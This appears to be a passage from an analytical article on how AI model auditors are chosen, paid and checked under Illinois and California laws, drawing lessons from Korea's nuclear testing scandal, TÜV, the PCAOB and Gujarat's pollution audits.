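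AB 1405's provisions on tips may be its most useful protection against falsification, since a tip started both Korean investigations. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so with good reason. Under such rules, a Saehan engineer who had seen the Canadian results could have gone to an agency outside the KEPCO group, though the agency would not have been required to investigate. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give it a chance to "cure or contest" the problem, which makes sense for a late form but is odd for a made-up result.

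These rules would probably not catch an unchecked pass like those the six state institutes issued in Korea. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep documents showing the basis for their results and to list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. An inspector could learn a lot from those files, but the law does not provide for routine inspections.

Illinois makes a later check even harder by letting a developer restrict the auditor from taking notes and from copying or keeping materials, to protect the developer's secrets. These precautions are understandable when the material includes the design of a model worth billions. But an auditor with no notes can't show anyone what it examined, so a careful audit would leave no more evidence than a cursory one. The law could instead require the developer to keep everything the auditor saw in a sealed archive, which would protect the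 secrets and still allow a second auditor to check the first one's work.

### The Korean reforms went further

After the cable case, South Korea put a body in charge of qualification testers and had the regulator inspect vendors. The first change addresses competence as well as honesty, because a tester's accreditation depends partly on its test facilities.

SB 813 comes closest to this. The agency must consider whether an applicant has people with enough technical expertise and how it handles conflicts of interest, and it can suspend or end a designation for misleading audit reports or poor documentation. After approval, Korean inspectors visit testing bodies every year, whereas a California verification organisation will send the agency an annual report on its own methods, governance and funding, so the state will rely mostly on what the auditor chooses to tell it.

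AB 1405 requires auditors to file a standard operating procedure, but nobody has the job of checking whether they follow it. Korean inspections caught testing bodies that weren't following their own registered programmes, which suggests how much could be missed without such checks. Korean-style visits would be a natural addition, since the agency will already have each auditor's procedure to check against.

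The AI equivalent of inspecting vendors is for the state to inspect developers, but Illinois relies on developers to report. They must normally summarise the risks from internal use of their models every three months and disclose a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. This is faster than any annual audit, but the information comes from the developers themselves, and a company that had lost track of its own agents would not know about an incident they caused until somebody told it.

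### What disclosure adds

Until the state laws apply, the closest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 answers a list of questions about the conditions of the evaluation and its own conflicts of interest.

Specific questions make it harder to leave things out unnoticed. A Korean institute could issue a certificate without mentioning that it had skipped the double testing. If the certificate had required the institute to state whether it had done both tests, the institute would have had to admit the gap or lie in writing, which is much easier to punish than an omission.

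The best disclosures can be frank. According to NPR, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free access to AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Readers can take this into account, though none of it proves bias.

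Accenture's work at Anthropic began less openly. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, the press releases about the embedded evaluators did not address this potential conflict. A damaging report from Faculty's evaluators could make it harder for Accenture, their parent company, to sell those tools.

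The state laws might not settle such a case. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but the act's definitions don't include the term, so a court would have to decide whether a sales partnership counts. AB 1405 also covers business relationships, which seems to fit a sales partnership better, but it applies only to audits of compliance with state law, and Faculty's evaluations may not be such audits.

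Disclosure can't do much for readers who have no alternative. A member of the public who reads METR's disclosure can only trust the report a little less. Most evaluators will also have something to disclose. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point.

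### Who should choose and pay?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million a year, about twice the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

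Their model is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. It began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but a boiler owner had a strong interest in strict inspection because the boiler stood in his own building. Many of the people an AI model could harm have no connection with its developer, so the companies that pay into an AI fund might prefer it to be lenient and could threaten to leave if it weren't. As with the Korean regulator's income from industry, it matters a great deal whether the law fixes the payment.

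Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should both contribute to the funding.

A fund could choose assessors at random from a qualified list, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. Many firms could probably learn to audit whether a company follows its own framework, so a random draw among ten of them would remove the developer's influence. But if only two groups can properly test a model's biological abilities, and one of them has a conflict of interest, the fund would have only one group left to choose.

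Illinois could adopt this with a fairly small amendment. Its act already requires developers to give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. If it required them to admit an auditor assigned by a fund, instead of hiring their own, they could no longer drop an auditor for being strict.

In an open letter in September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Those groups could then check one another's findings, and the arrangement would not have to wait for a new law. But the companies would still decide whom to invite.

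### An auditor of auditors

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check the files to see whether the auditors did the work properly.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want accreditation to have tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit protection against theft but not to assess biological risks.

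This kind of inspection would be affordable because there are few frontier developers. If ten companies each had an annual audit and the inspectors re-examined two audits at random each year, each audit would have a 20% chance of a second look, the same as a pollution reading in Gujarat. An auditor with one client would have a 67% chance of being inspected at least once in five years (1 − 0.8⁵). That would give it a reason to do the tests, provided the inspectors had evidence to examine and could recognise poor work.

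Finding inspectors could be difficult. The people best able to judge an AI audit already work for the evaluators or the developers, so a new body would have to hire from the same few dozen organisations. If many inspectors came from METR, for instance, they might share its habits and be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. Retired pollution officials or accountants couldn't easily do the whole job, though they could check basics such as whether the auditor had kept records and run the tests it listed.

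### The dispute between Freedman and Scholl

Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Freedman defends a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private verifiers to judge whether developers meet them. Developers who opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence.

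Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would measure it. Supporters also expect verifiers to compete by developing better tests, which a government department might be slow to do.

This account of Freedman's argument comes from Scholl, who thinks the idea is "catastrophically flawed". He doubts that a private verifier's findings would stay out of politics and points to vaccines, which are safe but remain politically disputed. His main objection is that developers who can choose among licensed verifiers will want one that is quick and cheap, so verifiers will provide the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price.

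He also argues that AI buyers may not push for strict checks as other buyers do. Someone who buys a building wants the builder to have followed the fire code, because the buyer will be inside if it burns. A company that buys an AI service might not mind light checking if most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. It may even take light checking as a sign that the developer is focusing on features.

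In the inequality for a false pass, Freedman relies on the large penalty of losing the licence. Scholl replies that exposure may come too late or not at all. Evidence from other industries mostly supports Scholl. Gujarat's old system already allowed the regulator to take away a dishonest auditor's licence, but false reports were still common. Official designation didn't make Korea's six institutes do the double testing.

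But Scholl goes too far if he means that licensed private auditors will always put speed and cost first. Gujarat's private auditors gave far fewer false passes once they no longer depended on the plants for work and somebody checked their readings. Freedman's system could include both features, although random assignment would leave less room for the competition he hopes for.

The final version of SB 813 is weaker than what Freedman wants, which partly addresses Scholl's objection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. Because a certificate protects a developer less in court, the developer has less reason to look for a lenient auditor,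 but also less reason to get certified at all.

Making audits compulsory would solve that problem but not the problem of minimal effort. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the least they can when an assessment is done to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both California laws, thinks strong requirements can prevent testing for show. The Illinois audits will be an early test of who is right. A fair sign would be whether the published reports ever describe a serious failing.

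### Could governments do the testing?

A government laboratory doesn't depend on developers for fees or repeat business. The British and American institutes already test frontier models, so those governments could expand them instead of using private auditors. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

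Public ownership wouldn't guarantee careful work either, as the Korean institutes showed. Without a legal right of access, a government tester depends on the developer's cooperation, just as METR does. Britain's AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5 but couldn't properly check OpenAI's fix.

A government may also want the industry to succeed quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". An official whose test results would delay an American model might feel some pressure to interpret them more favorably.

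South Korea's government was in a similar position, since it controlled the power company and needed the electricity. Its nuclear regulator still kept reactors shut during the 2013 power shortage. The regulator had the legal authority to do this and very clear evidence that the cable had failed. An American AI tester would currently have no authority to stop a release, and in most cases its results would be less clear.

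Government testing may be most valuable as a check on private auditors. A public laboratory that repeated one evaluation in five would need far fewer people than one that repeated every evaluation, and its results would show which assessors were reliable. It would need access to the exact version of the model that the assessor had tested, but the audit rules in Illinois and California don't give the state a right to that access. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law, but in September 2026 one of its supporters was still calling for a committee vote.
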